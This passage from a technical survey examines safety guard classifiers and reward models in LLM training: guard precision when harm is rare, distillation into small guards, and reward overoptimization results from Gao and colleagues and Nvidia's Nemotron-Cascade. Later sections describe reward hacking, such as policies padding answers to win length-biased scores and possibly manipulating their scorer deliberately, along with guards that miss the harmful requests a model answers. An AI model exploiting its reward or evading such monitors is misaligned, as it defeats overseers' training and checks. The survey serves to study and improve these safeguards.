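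Even the most accurate guards have low precision when harmful responses are rare. On final responses in Wu and colleagues' test, the larger YuFeng-XGuard had the highest F1, 86.1%, with a recall of 89.4% and a false-positive rate of 14.8%. If 1% of the responses had been harmful instead of 45%, the same error rates would have given a precision of 6% and an F1 of 11%. Many of the harmless responses in that test are answers to harmful prompts, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary conversation, but safety training also uses many such prompts.

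When harmful responses are rare, a larger scorer makes flags much more reliable only if it raises fewer false alarms. In the example with 1% harmful responses, raising recall from 80% to 90% increases precision from 14% to 15%, while halving the false-positive rate increases it to 24%. In HaloGuard, greater model size mostly improved recall, so a larger model of that kind would find more of the remaining harm without making its flags much more reliable.

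### Recall on the requests a model answers

The example also assumes that recall stays at 80% while the policy improves. That is probably optimistic, because the harmful requests that a model still answers tend to be the ones that guards miss. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this with three wordings of each of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. The target model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, wrote eight responses to each wording, and a request counted as answered in that wording if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 requests in one wording, 71 in another and 12 in the third.

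Karne then set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The table shows recall for the version that the model answered most often.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
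| WildGuard | 7 billion | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

In all three versions, every guard flagged a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. A standard benchmark would not show this gap. For example, Llama Guard 3 would have looked strong on the version the model almost always refused, where it flagged 94% of requests.

The largest guard has the best recall on answered requests in this table, but not on the other versions. On the version with 71 answered requests, it caught 39% of them, while Qwen3Guard caught 69% and WildGuard 73%. Its scores were also so close to the maximum that some verdicts changed from run to run, and Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

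The guards would be right to flag fewer of the answered requests if the model answered the milder requests and refused the serious ones, so Karne checked for this in two ways. In each of eight harm categories, recall pooled over the four guards was higher on refused requests than on answered ones. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in the least-answered version but answered in another, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 86%. With a second target model, Qwen3-32B, the ratios for the most-answered version were smaller, between 1.0 and 3.4. Loosening the threshold until the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts narrowed the gap, but the average ratio was still 1.7.

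This study tested the guards only on single English prompts, whereas a scorer in training also reads the response, which may reveal harm that the prompt doesn't. Nobody had trained the target model against these guards, so the overlap between the harmful prompts it answers and those the guards miss existed before any optimization. If that overlap carries over to responses, then as the policy learns to refuse more harmful prompts, a guard's recall on the remaining harmful responses will fall. In the example with 1% harmful responses, a drop in recall from 80% to 40% would cut precision from 14% to about 7%.

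Better training data closed much of the gap without a larger model. Karne fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and 450 harmless ones, each in all three versions, and reset the threshold to the same 1%. On held-out requests that the target model answered, recall rose from 24% to 89%. But the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 9.4% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a computer process.

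## How are a large scorer's judgments distilled into a small guard model?

Developers train guard models on tens of thousands to over a million labeled examples. Labeling that many by hand is expensive, so most of the labels come from a larger model. This is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The developer runs the large scorer once over the guard's training set, and the student then rates every response in the policy's training run.

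Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They collected about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and removed those that also appeared in their test data. The teacher, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, then labeled each prompt as safe or assigned it to a category of harm, which took about eight hours on a GPU with only 8 GB of memory. Next, they trained six students on the labels. The last step is to set the student's threshold, the probability above which a text counts as unsafe.

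Developers normally set the threshold using labeled examples held out from the student's training. They can choose what share of harmless text the guard may flag and adjust the threshold to match, as Karne did with 1%. This requires many harmless examples. Cruz Filho and colleagues had none in their development set, so tuning on it would have lowered the threshold without showing any increase in false positives. They left it at 0.5 for every model. The held-out labels should also come from a source other than the teacher, or the test will measure only how closely the student agrees with the teacher.

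A guard that supplies a reward also needs harmful responses to learn from, but models with safety training rarely write them. The Qwen Team got them from base models, which have had only pretraining.

### Labels and probabilities

For each text, the teacher gives a probability $t$ that it is unsafe. The developer can round $t$ to a hard label and train the student with binary cross-entropy, or train the student to match $t$ itself. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, combine the two:

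$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,s) + \lambda\,\big[-c\log s-(1-c)\log(1-s)\big]$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,s) = t\log\frac{t}{s} + (1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the student's probability, $c$ is the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

A hard label doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose the teacher gives one response a 0.55 probability of being unsafe and another 0.99. Both get the label "unsafe", and cross-entropy pushes the student towards 1 on both. The KL term pushes it towards 0.55 on the first, so the student learns that this response is borderline.

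Together, the two terms train the student towards a single target, $(1-\lambda)t + \lambda c$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit, the raw score behind $s$, is $s$ minus this target. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Lee and colleagues used, the targets for the two responses are 0.775 and 0.995. If a person had labeled the first response safe, its target would be 0.275, so a human label can outweigh the teacher's score when the teacher is uncertain.

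In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) measured how much a teacher improves a small guard. Their guards classify each new prompt by reading it alongside a few similar prompts that are already labeled. A guard with 149 million parameters, trained without a teacher, reached an average F1 of 79.2% after 600 attempts at tuning its settings. A 395-million-parameter guard reached 83.1% in 100 attempts. With the larger guard as its teacher, the small one reached 82.1%, also in 100 attempts, closing about three quarters of the gap. The best mix gave the KL term a weight of 0.6 and cross-entropy 0.4.

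Lee and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from hard labels. They varied the temperature, a number that divides the teacher's logits before they become probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.75, and a temperature close to zero turns it into 1, which is the hard label. The two experiments used different teachers, students and data, so we can't tell from them when probabilities help. A developer whose teacher returns only a written verdict may not be at a disadvantage.

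### The Llama Guard line

The first Llama Guard, from 2023, has 7 billion parameters. Meta fine-tuned a general language model to read a list of harm categories and a conversation, then write "safe", or "unsafe" and the categories that apply. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have 8 billion parameters each.

When Lee and colleagues compared the models on four benchmarks, average F1 rose from 57.9% for the first model to 69.6% for the second and 70.8% for the third. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, hardly changed, at 76.8%, 74.9% and 77.2%. Much of the F1 gain may therefore come from a threshold that suits these benchmarks better, with little improvement in how the models rank texts by harmfulness.

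Llama Guard 3 also came in a version with 1 billion parameters. In 2024 Meta released a compressed version of that size for phones, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, and described it in a paper of the same name (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024). Both start from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model. Meta fine-tuned both on labeled conversations and also applied pruning, quantization and distillation to the phone version.

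Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. The team cut 4 of the 16 layers and about a fifth of the feed-forward units in the remaining layers, which reduced the model from 2.8 GB to 2.1 GB. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduced the size to about 0.5 GB, and the team simulated most of this rounding during fine-tuning so that the model could adapt to it. Because the guard only outputs 20 different tokens, the team also cut the output layer from 128,000 tokens to those 20, which brought the final size to 440 MB.

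During fine-tuning, the student was distilled by learning to match the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard gave each token of the verdict, including the number of the harm category. F1 was 1.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper calls the teacher Llama Guard 2 in its introduction but Llama Guard 3 where it describes the method.

The table gives the results on Meta's internal test, in percent. The figures for other languages are averages over eight languages.

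| Guard | Size | F1, English | False-positive rate, English | F1, other languages | False-positive rate, other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.9 GB | 93.9 | 4.0 | 88.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.8 GB | 89.9 | 9.0 | 85.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.4 GB | 90.4 | 8.4 | 84.5 | 10.9 |

In English, the compressed guard did slightly better than the ordinary 1-billion-parameter one. Its false-positive rate was higher in six of the other languages and the same in the remaining two. The loss is larger when going from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion, which at least doubles the false-positive rate.

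Most of the sevenfold reduction in size comes from quantization, which mainly saves memory. The number of operations per token falls much less, because pruning removed only about a quarter of the parameters.

### A 435-million-parameter student

Lee and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3 8B into DeBERTa-v3-large, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. DeBERTa is an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions and outputs a label directly instead of generating it as text. The harmful prompts in the training set, WildGuardMix, weren't varied enough for such a small model, so the team had a language model write 100,000 more. For each new prompt, a second model wrote a refusal and a third wrote a harmful answer. Llama Guard then labeled each prompt alone, with the refusal, and with the harmful answer.

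The student's average F1 on the four benchmarks was 73.6%, compared with 70.8% for its teacher. The student may have outperformed its teacher because it also learned from WildGuardMix's original labels. One of the four benchmarks is WildGuardMix's own test set.

The new prompts raised the average area under the precision–recall curve by 4.0 points, but raised F1 by only 0.8. The gain in area came from the two benchmarks that contain only prompts. The area rose by 0.4 points on one of the two benchmarks that test responses and fell by 0.7 on the other. The extra data would therefore probably do little for a scorer in safety training.

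F1 still rose with the size of the student, from 64.4% at 71 million parameters to 70.9% at 184 million and 73.6% at 435 million. The type of model also mattered, as a 494-million-parameter Qwen2, which generates text, reached only 69.1% on the same data. Guo and colleagues likewise found that an encoder with 395 million parameters did better than a text-generating model with 2.8 billion.

The 435-million-parameter student took a quarter of the teacher's time per token and cost about a quarter as much to run. It was also easier to update. After fine-tuning on 25 harmful exchanges in an encoding that neither model had recognized, the student detected most attacks that used it, while the teacher still detected them poorly.

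### Six students of one teacher

Cruz Filho and colleagues trained students ranging from a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, which writes its verdict as text, to two networks with about 4 million parameters. Another student has no neural network and uses the frequencies of words and letter sequences. All of them learned from hard labels for seven categories of harm. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 supplied nearly all of these labels. The 1-billion-parameter version, which the paper also calls a teacher, decided only about 140 doubtful cases.

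The team tested every model on prompts that neither teacher had labeled. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories. The reference set has 1,176 prompts from a public safety standard, and the adversarial set has 3,000. The team measured the false-positive rate on 600 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, reference | Macro-F1, adversarial | False-positive rate |
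| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 55.6 | 58.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (teacher) | 1 billion | 54.5 | 59.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 50.3 | 56.8 | 3.8 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 50.0 | 61.8 | 10.3 |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 49.9 | 59.6 | 20.7 |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 43.9 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 45.1 | 50.2 | 20.8 |
| Word frequencies | – | 52.9 | 53.3 | 25.2 |

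The two teachers have similar macro-F1 scores. The main difference is that the smaller one raises more than twice as many false alarms, which a developer would miss by comparing them only on harmful prompts.

Both teachers score higher than every student on the reference set. On the adversarial set, Qwen2.5, DistilBERT and MiniLM match the teachers, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The paper claims this result for students between 16 and about 2,000 times smaller than the teacher, but its scores support the claim only down to MiniLM, which is about 360 times smaller. The two 4-million-parameter networks are clearly worse.

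Both of these sets contain only harmful prompts, so flagging text too readily barely lowers a model's score. This may be why the word-frequency model scores higher than every neural student on the reference set even though it flags a quarter of harmless prompts. MiniLM matches the teachers on adversarial text but flags a fifth of harmless prompts.

Qwen2.5 is the only student that keeps the larger teacher's low false-positive rate. It raised 23 false alarms on the 600 harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 29, but this difference is too small to show that the student is better. It flagged slightly fewer of the harmful prompts, 70.8% compared with the teacher's 73.6%. DistilBERT flagged more of them, 77.1%, but its false-positive rate was more than twice the teacher's. If only 1% of texts were harmful, these rates would give a precision of 16% for Qwen2.5, 13% for the teacher and 7%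 for DistilBERT. A higher threshold might bring DistilBERT closer to the other two, but the study didn't test one.

About two thirds of the training prompts were labeled safe, and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so the team gave harmful examples from rare categories up to 12 times as much weight in the loss. Without these weights, TextCNN's macro-F1 on the reference set fell from 42.2% to 25.1%, and the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, so part of the weights' effect was to make the model flag more prompts, including safe ones. Two other changes to the training data moved macro-F1 by about 2 points or less. Differences of that size mean little, because the same kind of network scored 45.1% in the main comparison, 2.9 points higher than the 42.2% in this test.

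The students are fast enough to run without a GPU. On a desktop processor, DistilBERT took 24 milliseconds per prompt, and Qwen2.5, with its parameters rounded to 8 bits, took 128 milliseconds. The rounding lowered its macro-F1 on the reference set from 50.3% to 46.7%. Rounding to 4 bits did not reduce the performance of Meta's guard in English, perhaps because Meta included the rounding in training, whereas Cruz Filho and colleagues applied it afterwards.

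All of this concerns prompts. The students never learned to judge responses, so the study is only indirect evidence about scorers for safety training.

### Labels by vote

A developer can also combine labels from several teacher models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of 1.19 million prompts and responses. Several large Qwen models classified the unlabeled examples, and the Qwen Team combined the results by voting, guided by a small set of human labels. The combined labels reached an F1 above 90% on human-labeled examples.

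The "controversial" label came from a second round. The team split the data in half and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. The classifiers trained on one half then labeled the other, and the team marked an example "controversial" when the strict and loose classifiers gave it different labels.

In a third round, the team split the data again and used Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Models trained on one half corrected the labels of the other, because a model can memorize the wrong labels in its own training data and would then repeat them.

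For the 4-billion-parameter guard, the corrected labels raised average F1 on prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode. On responses, the gains were 0.50 and 0.76 points. Results on individual benchmarks ranged from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 1.3. Small average gains would be expected if the vote had already removed most of the errors this method can find. A mistake that appears in both halves of the data remains, because the models trained on either half learn it.

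### Rewards from the policy's own activations

Another option is to skip the separate guard and compute the reward from the policy's internal activations, as *PAIR* does for agents. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to safety in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. When a language model reads a response, each layer produces a vector for the last token, and in Llama 2 these vectors are distributed differently for safe and unsafe responses. The team trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors and a small gate that combines the classifiers' outputs into one reward. They trained the classifiers on an existing set of safety preferences, but a large scorer could also supply such preferences.

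They used this reward in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Standard DPO treats the chosen response as certainly better than the rejected one. Deng and colleagues replaced that certainty with a confidence $\gamma = \sigma(\alpha(r_c - r_r))$, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for the two rewards with a scaling constant $\alpha$.

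The policy then learns to prefer the chosen response with probability $\gamma$ instead of 1. Because training changes the policy's activations, the team also updated the reward model on every batch.

Two guard models rated the trained policies' answers to three sets of test prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average share of unsafe answers was 25.7% after standard DPO, 21.4% with the new reward, and 17.1% after online training, in which the policy keeps writing new responses and a 7-billion-parameter reward model rates them. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the corresponding shares were 25.7%, 24.6% and 22.6%. Best-of-n selection with the new reward reduced unsafe answers from 41.1% to 25.1% for the smaller model but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for the larger one, so some models' activations provide a much weaker signal than others'.

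The paper estimates that the new method takes 2.1 times as many operations as ordinary fine-tuning, and that online training takes 688 times as many. This comparison overstates the advantage of a small scorer. Nearly all of the difference comes from generating new responses, and the estimate assumes that the policy reprocesses the whole text for each token it writes. Language models normally store the intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them. With storage, the same arithmetic puts online training at about 8 times the operations of fine-tuning.

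### Errors the student inherits

The student fits a pattern across many examples, so the teacher's random mistakes partly cancel out, but its systematic mistakes do not. In Cruz Filho and colleagues' data, the teacher often failed to flag synthetic records full of personal information. The team corrected 1,711 labels by rule, which they could do only because they knew what those records contained.

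The students also copied the form of the teacher's verdicts. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training set listed two categories of harm, and the Qwen2.5 student never listed two on the test prompts.

The harmful advice category shows how hard it can be to trace an inherited error. The teacher recognized only about 14% of the prompts, and the students did about as badly. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is poorly defined, because models of such different sizes all fail on it. That may be true, but the students learned the category from the teacher's labels and would probably have failed even if the definition were clear. Labels from people or from an unrelated teacher would help distinguish between the two explanations.

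### Agreement on text that optimization produces

A student that agrees with its teacher on almost all collected text may still disagree with it on what a policy writes after training against the student. Lee and colleagues tested this by using small classifiers as rewards. They trained a language model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another model. Developers use such prompts to find weaknesses before release. The reward rose with the classifier's probability that the exchange was harmful. After training, the teacher rated the exchanges that 1,024 of the new prompts produced.

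With the distilled student as the reward, the average score was 0.83 in training and 0.82 when scored by the teacher. Two other small classifiers, both built to detect hate speech, gave 0.84 in training, but the teacher scored the resulting exchanges at 0.00. Training took about 9 hours with the student and 17 hours with the teacher. Training directly against the teacher gave a score of 0.99, so the student was a usable proxy but not equivalent to the teacher.

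This prompt writer earned reward when the student flagged its text, so it could exploit only false alarms. A policy in safety training exploits harm that the student misses. A student that flagged only the most obvious harm could therefore do well in this experiment and still be a poor reward model for such a policy.

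## Why is a small reward model overoptimized sooner?

Size is one reason some scorers withstand more optimization than others before a policy learns to exploit their errors. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 using reward models whose sizes spanned a factor of 1,000. As the policy optimized a reward model's score, the real quality of its responses rose, peaked and then fell. With a smaller reward model, the peak was lower and came after less optimization.

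### An experiment with a known right answer

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold scorer, because they had to measure quality at many points along each run and human raters would have been very expensive. The gold scorer labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no random errors. The researchers kept 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000.

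They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, and set the KL penalty to zero. The gold scorer rated the results but influenced the policy only through the labels used to train the proxy. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and the prompts were general instructions. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation over the starting policy's average.

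One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten of the policy's answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score of the chosen answer can't fall as the number of answers grows, but the gold score on a single prompt rises and falls irregularly. The gold score's smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

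### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit these averages if they measured optimization by the square root of the KL divergence,

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy. The gold reward under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning is then approximately

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

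The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the square root. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at distance $d$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$, however good its scorer is. The formula for reinforcement learning exceeds this limit very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably doesn't hold there.

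For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak lies at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

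An example with invented coefficients shows how much $\beta$ matters. Suppose two proxies both have an $\alpha$ of 1, but $\beta$ is 0.25 for the smaller proxy and 0.20 for the larger one. Setting the divergence at each peak equal to $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of samples.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence at the peak | $n$ at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at $n$ = 60,000 |
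| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4.00 nats | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

A 20% reduction in $\beta$ lets the developer choose from about nine times as many responses before quality falls, and raises the best achievable reward by a quarter. The smaller proxy is also less forgiving. The best-of-n formula can be rewritten as

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} - \beta\,(d - d^*)^2$$

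so the cost of overshooting the peak by a given distance is proportional to $\beta$. At 60,000 samples, the policy has lost a third of its peak reward with the smaller proxy and only 7% with the larger one.

Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to $\beta$, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.50 to 0.40 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.1 and raises its reward from 1.36 to 1.79. Since $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when there is no KL penalty, the developer could train for about 65% more steps before reaching the peak. After the peak, reward falls more gradually than with best-of-n. At twice the peak's distance, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning retains 61% of its peak gain.

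Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), then found that it also fit at 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data alone, since many curves can fit a single rise and fall.

In both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, so only $\beta$ varied with size. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ also varied. The trends were approximately logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed the coefficient by about the same amount.

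A logarithmic decline can't continue forever, because $\beta$ would reach zero at some finite size and overoptimization would disappear. The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of size. The gold scorer and the proxies shared an architecture, so as a proxy grew it became more like the model that had produced its labels. A proxy trained on human labels doesn't become more like its labelers in this way as it grows. Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic results may not carry over to real settings because reward models' scores are substantially correlated with each other.

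### Selection on noise

The simplest cause of overoptimization is random error. Suppose the proxy's score $\hat{X}$ is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. When the policy or the sampler selects a response with a high score, it selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both $X$ and $Z$ follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of a response with score $\hat{x}$ is

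$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent improvement that is real. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ both average zero and $X$ has a variance of 1. A response that scores 2 then has an expected gold reward of 1 if the noise $Z$ also has a variance of 1, and 1.6 if the noise has a variance of 0.25.

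Under the same assumptions, the proxy with noisier scores would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and the other would rank 85% correctly. With this 10-point difference in accuracy, the noisier proxy would keep half of its apparent gain, while the other would keep four fifths. Small scorers usually make more random errors, so they lose more of the apparent gain. Averaging several scorers can reduce this loss if their errors are independent.

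But noise of this kind can't explain the peak, because in the formula the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy's score, only more slowly. The gold scores in the experiment eventually fell, so either the noise had a different form, such as rare but very large errors, or something else caused the decline. Gao and colleagues connect the slower rise in gold reward to $\alpha$. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, and the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ measures how much of the gain was noise from the start.

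### Responses unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline itself mainly to a second cause, the growing mismatch between the proxy's training data and what the policy writes, as in the earlier example of ever longer answers. They expect this mismatch to account for most of $\beta$, and they interpret the fall in $\beta$ with size as a sign that larger models are more robust. They didn't separate the two causes in an experiment, so this remains an interpretation.

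A feature can also mislead when the kind of text stays the same. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a proxy may learn to use length as a sign of quality. A policy that pads its answers then raises its reward without adding information. Quality stays level instead of rising, much as it does with noise.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a scorer compresses many aspects of quality into one number, and that limited capacity is one reason it loses some of them. Responses that differ in quality then receive the same score, so training does not push the policy toward the better one. The score still reflects simple features, such as length and an authoritative tone, because they are easy to learn. By this account, a small scorer relies more on these features and treats more responses as equivalent, which gives the policy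 more ways to score well without improving its responses. This explanation fits the evidence, but the survey offers it as a hypothesis.

A scorer can rate unfamiliar text too high or too low, and rating a bad response too low does no harm. Rating one too high matters because optimization searches for responses that the scorer overrates. The scorer might therefore look accurate on a small sample of unfamiliar responses, while the policy still finds the rare ones that the scorer greatly overrates.

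A capable policy might also manipulate its scorer deliberately. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to do this and warn that the laws may break down for policies that can. Current policies are far more capable than the GPT-3 models in the experiment, which is a good reason not to use the fitted curves to decide how long they can safely be trained.

### Is it size or accuracy?

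If a large proxy does better only because it predicts the gold scorer's choices more accurately, a small one with the same accuracy should do just as well. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing proxies that varied in size and training data. Proxies with similar validation loss, which is the average error on held-out comparisons, tended to produce similar gold rewards when used to select the best of 1,000 responses. They call this weak evidence that validation loss determines robustness, regardless of how a proxy achieves it.

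That would help a developer with a small scorer, since more or better training data could make up for its size. More comparisons did improve the gold rewards in the experiment, although the effect didn't fit a formula as cleanly as the effect of size did. But the result comes from one family of models trained in one way, so two scorers with equal accuracy but different training methods may not withstand the same amount of optimization.

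The policy's size had little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, each optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

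Two policy sizes are too few to settle the question, and other evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, reaching a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. It also cites a finding that, under direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. In DPO the policy's own probabilities define the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger scorer, and better scoring may explain why the larger model overoptimized less.

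A KL penalty didn't make the proxy more robust. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given distance from its starting point, the penalized policy had a higher proxy score but no measurable advantage in gold reward. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

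If this result holds more widely, a developer can use the penalty to stop before the peak but not to raise the peak. A small proxy then needs a stronger penalty or a shorter run. The proxy's score keeps rising after the peak, so someone has to find the peak by checking the policy's responses during the run with a better scorer or human raters. DeepSeek limited optimization in a similar way by using preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps of R1's training.

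### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The largest proxy in the 2022 experiment had 3 billion parameters, which many developers would now call small. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same kind of preference data, about 82,000 pairs from human annotators and language models. They then used the same reinforcement learning recipe to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against the different reward models.

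The main test was ArenaHard, in which a large language model compares answers to difficult user requests. One version controls for style by adjusting for features such as length and formatting, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy on it. The score of the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model depended much more on whether the test controlled for style. That policy's responses also grew longer as its reward increased, while response length stayed far more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. Training with the small reward model had apparently led the policy to write at length, the kind of exploitation that Gao and colleagues used as their example.

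The benefit of a larger reward model varied by task. The policy trained with the largest reward model was about 3% more accurate on a set of competition math problems than the one trained with the smallest, although the training prompts contained no math. On programming tests, the choice of reward model made a difference of less than 1%.

The Nvidia team also found that reinforcement learning often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data. The team therefore took its prompts from the reward model's training set. This removes one source of unfamiliar text, but the responses can still become unfamiliar because the policy changes them as it learns.

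With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, even familiar prompts weren't enough to keep training stable. The first version of the recipe ran for 350 steps before the best checkpoint, and the final version for 950. Two changes produced the difference:

- The team averaged the training loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses no longer counted for more than short ones. This extended the run to 550 steps.
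- It then limited extreme rewards. It normalized the rewards within each group of responses, as DeepSeek's formula does, and then applied the function tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. A response three standard deviations above average then counts only about 1.3 times as much as a response one standard deviation above, instead of three times as much.

The second change reduces the influence of a response the scorer rates far too highly. The extra training it allowed raised the ordinary ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The difference is small, but it suggests at least some of the later improvement was in style.

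The team also recommends a KL penalty for unstable runs. All three versions of this recipe used the same penalty, so comparing them doesn't show how much it helped. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training without the penalty or either of the other measures gave a slightly higher ArenaHard score (91.0 compared with 90.0).

These results show an effect in the same direction as the 2022 experiment, but they don't test its laws. The Nvidia team had no gold scorer and didn't report quality as a function of KL divergence. ArenaHard also relies on a language model that has its own biases.

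Differences other than size also mattered among the team's reward models. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, the reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 92.0%. One based on the newer 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 91.7%, and only 46.4% in its reasoning mode. The team suspects that its preference data suited models of that kind poorly.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

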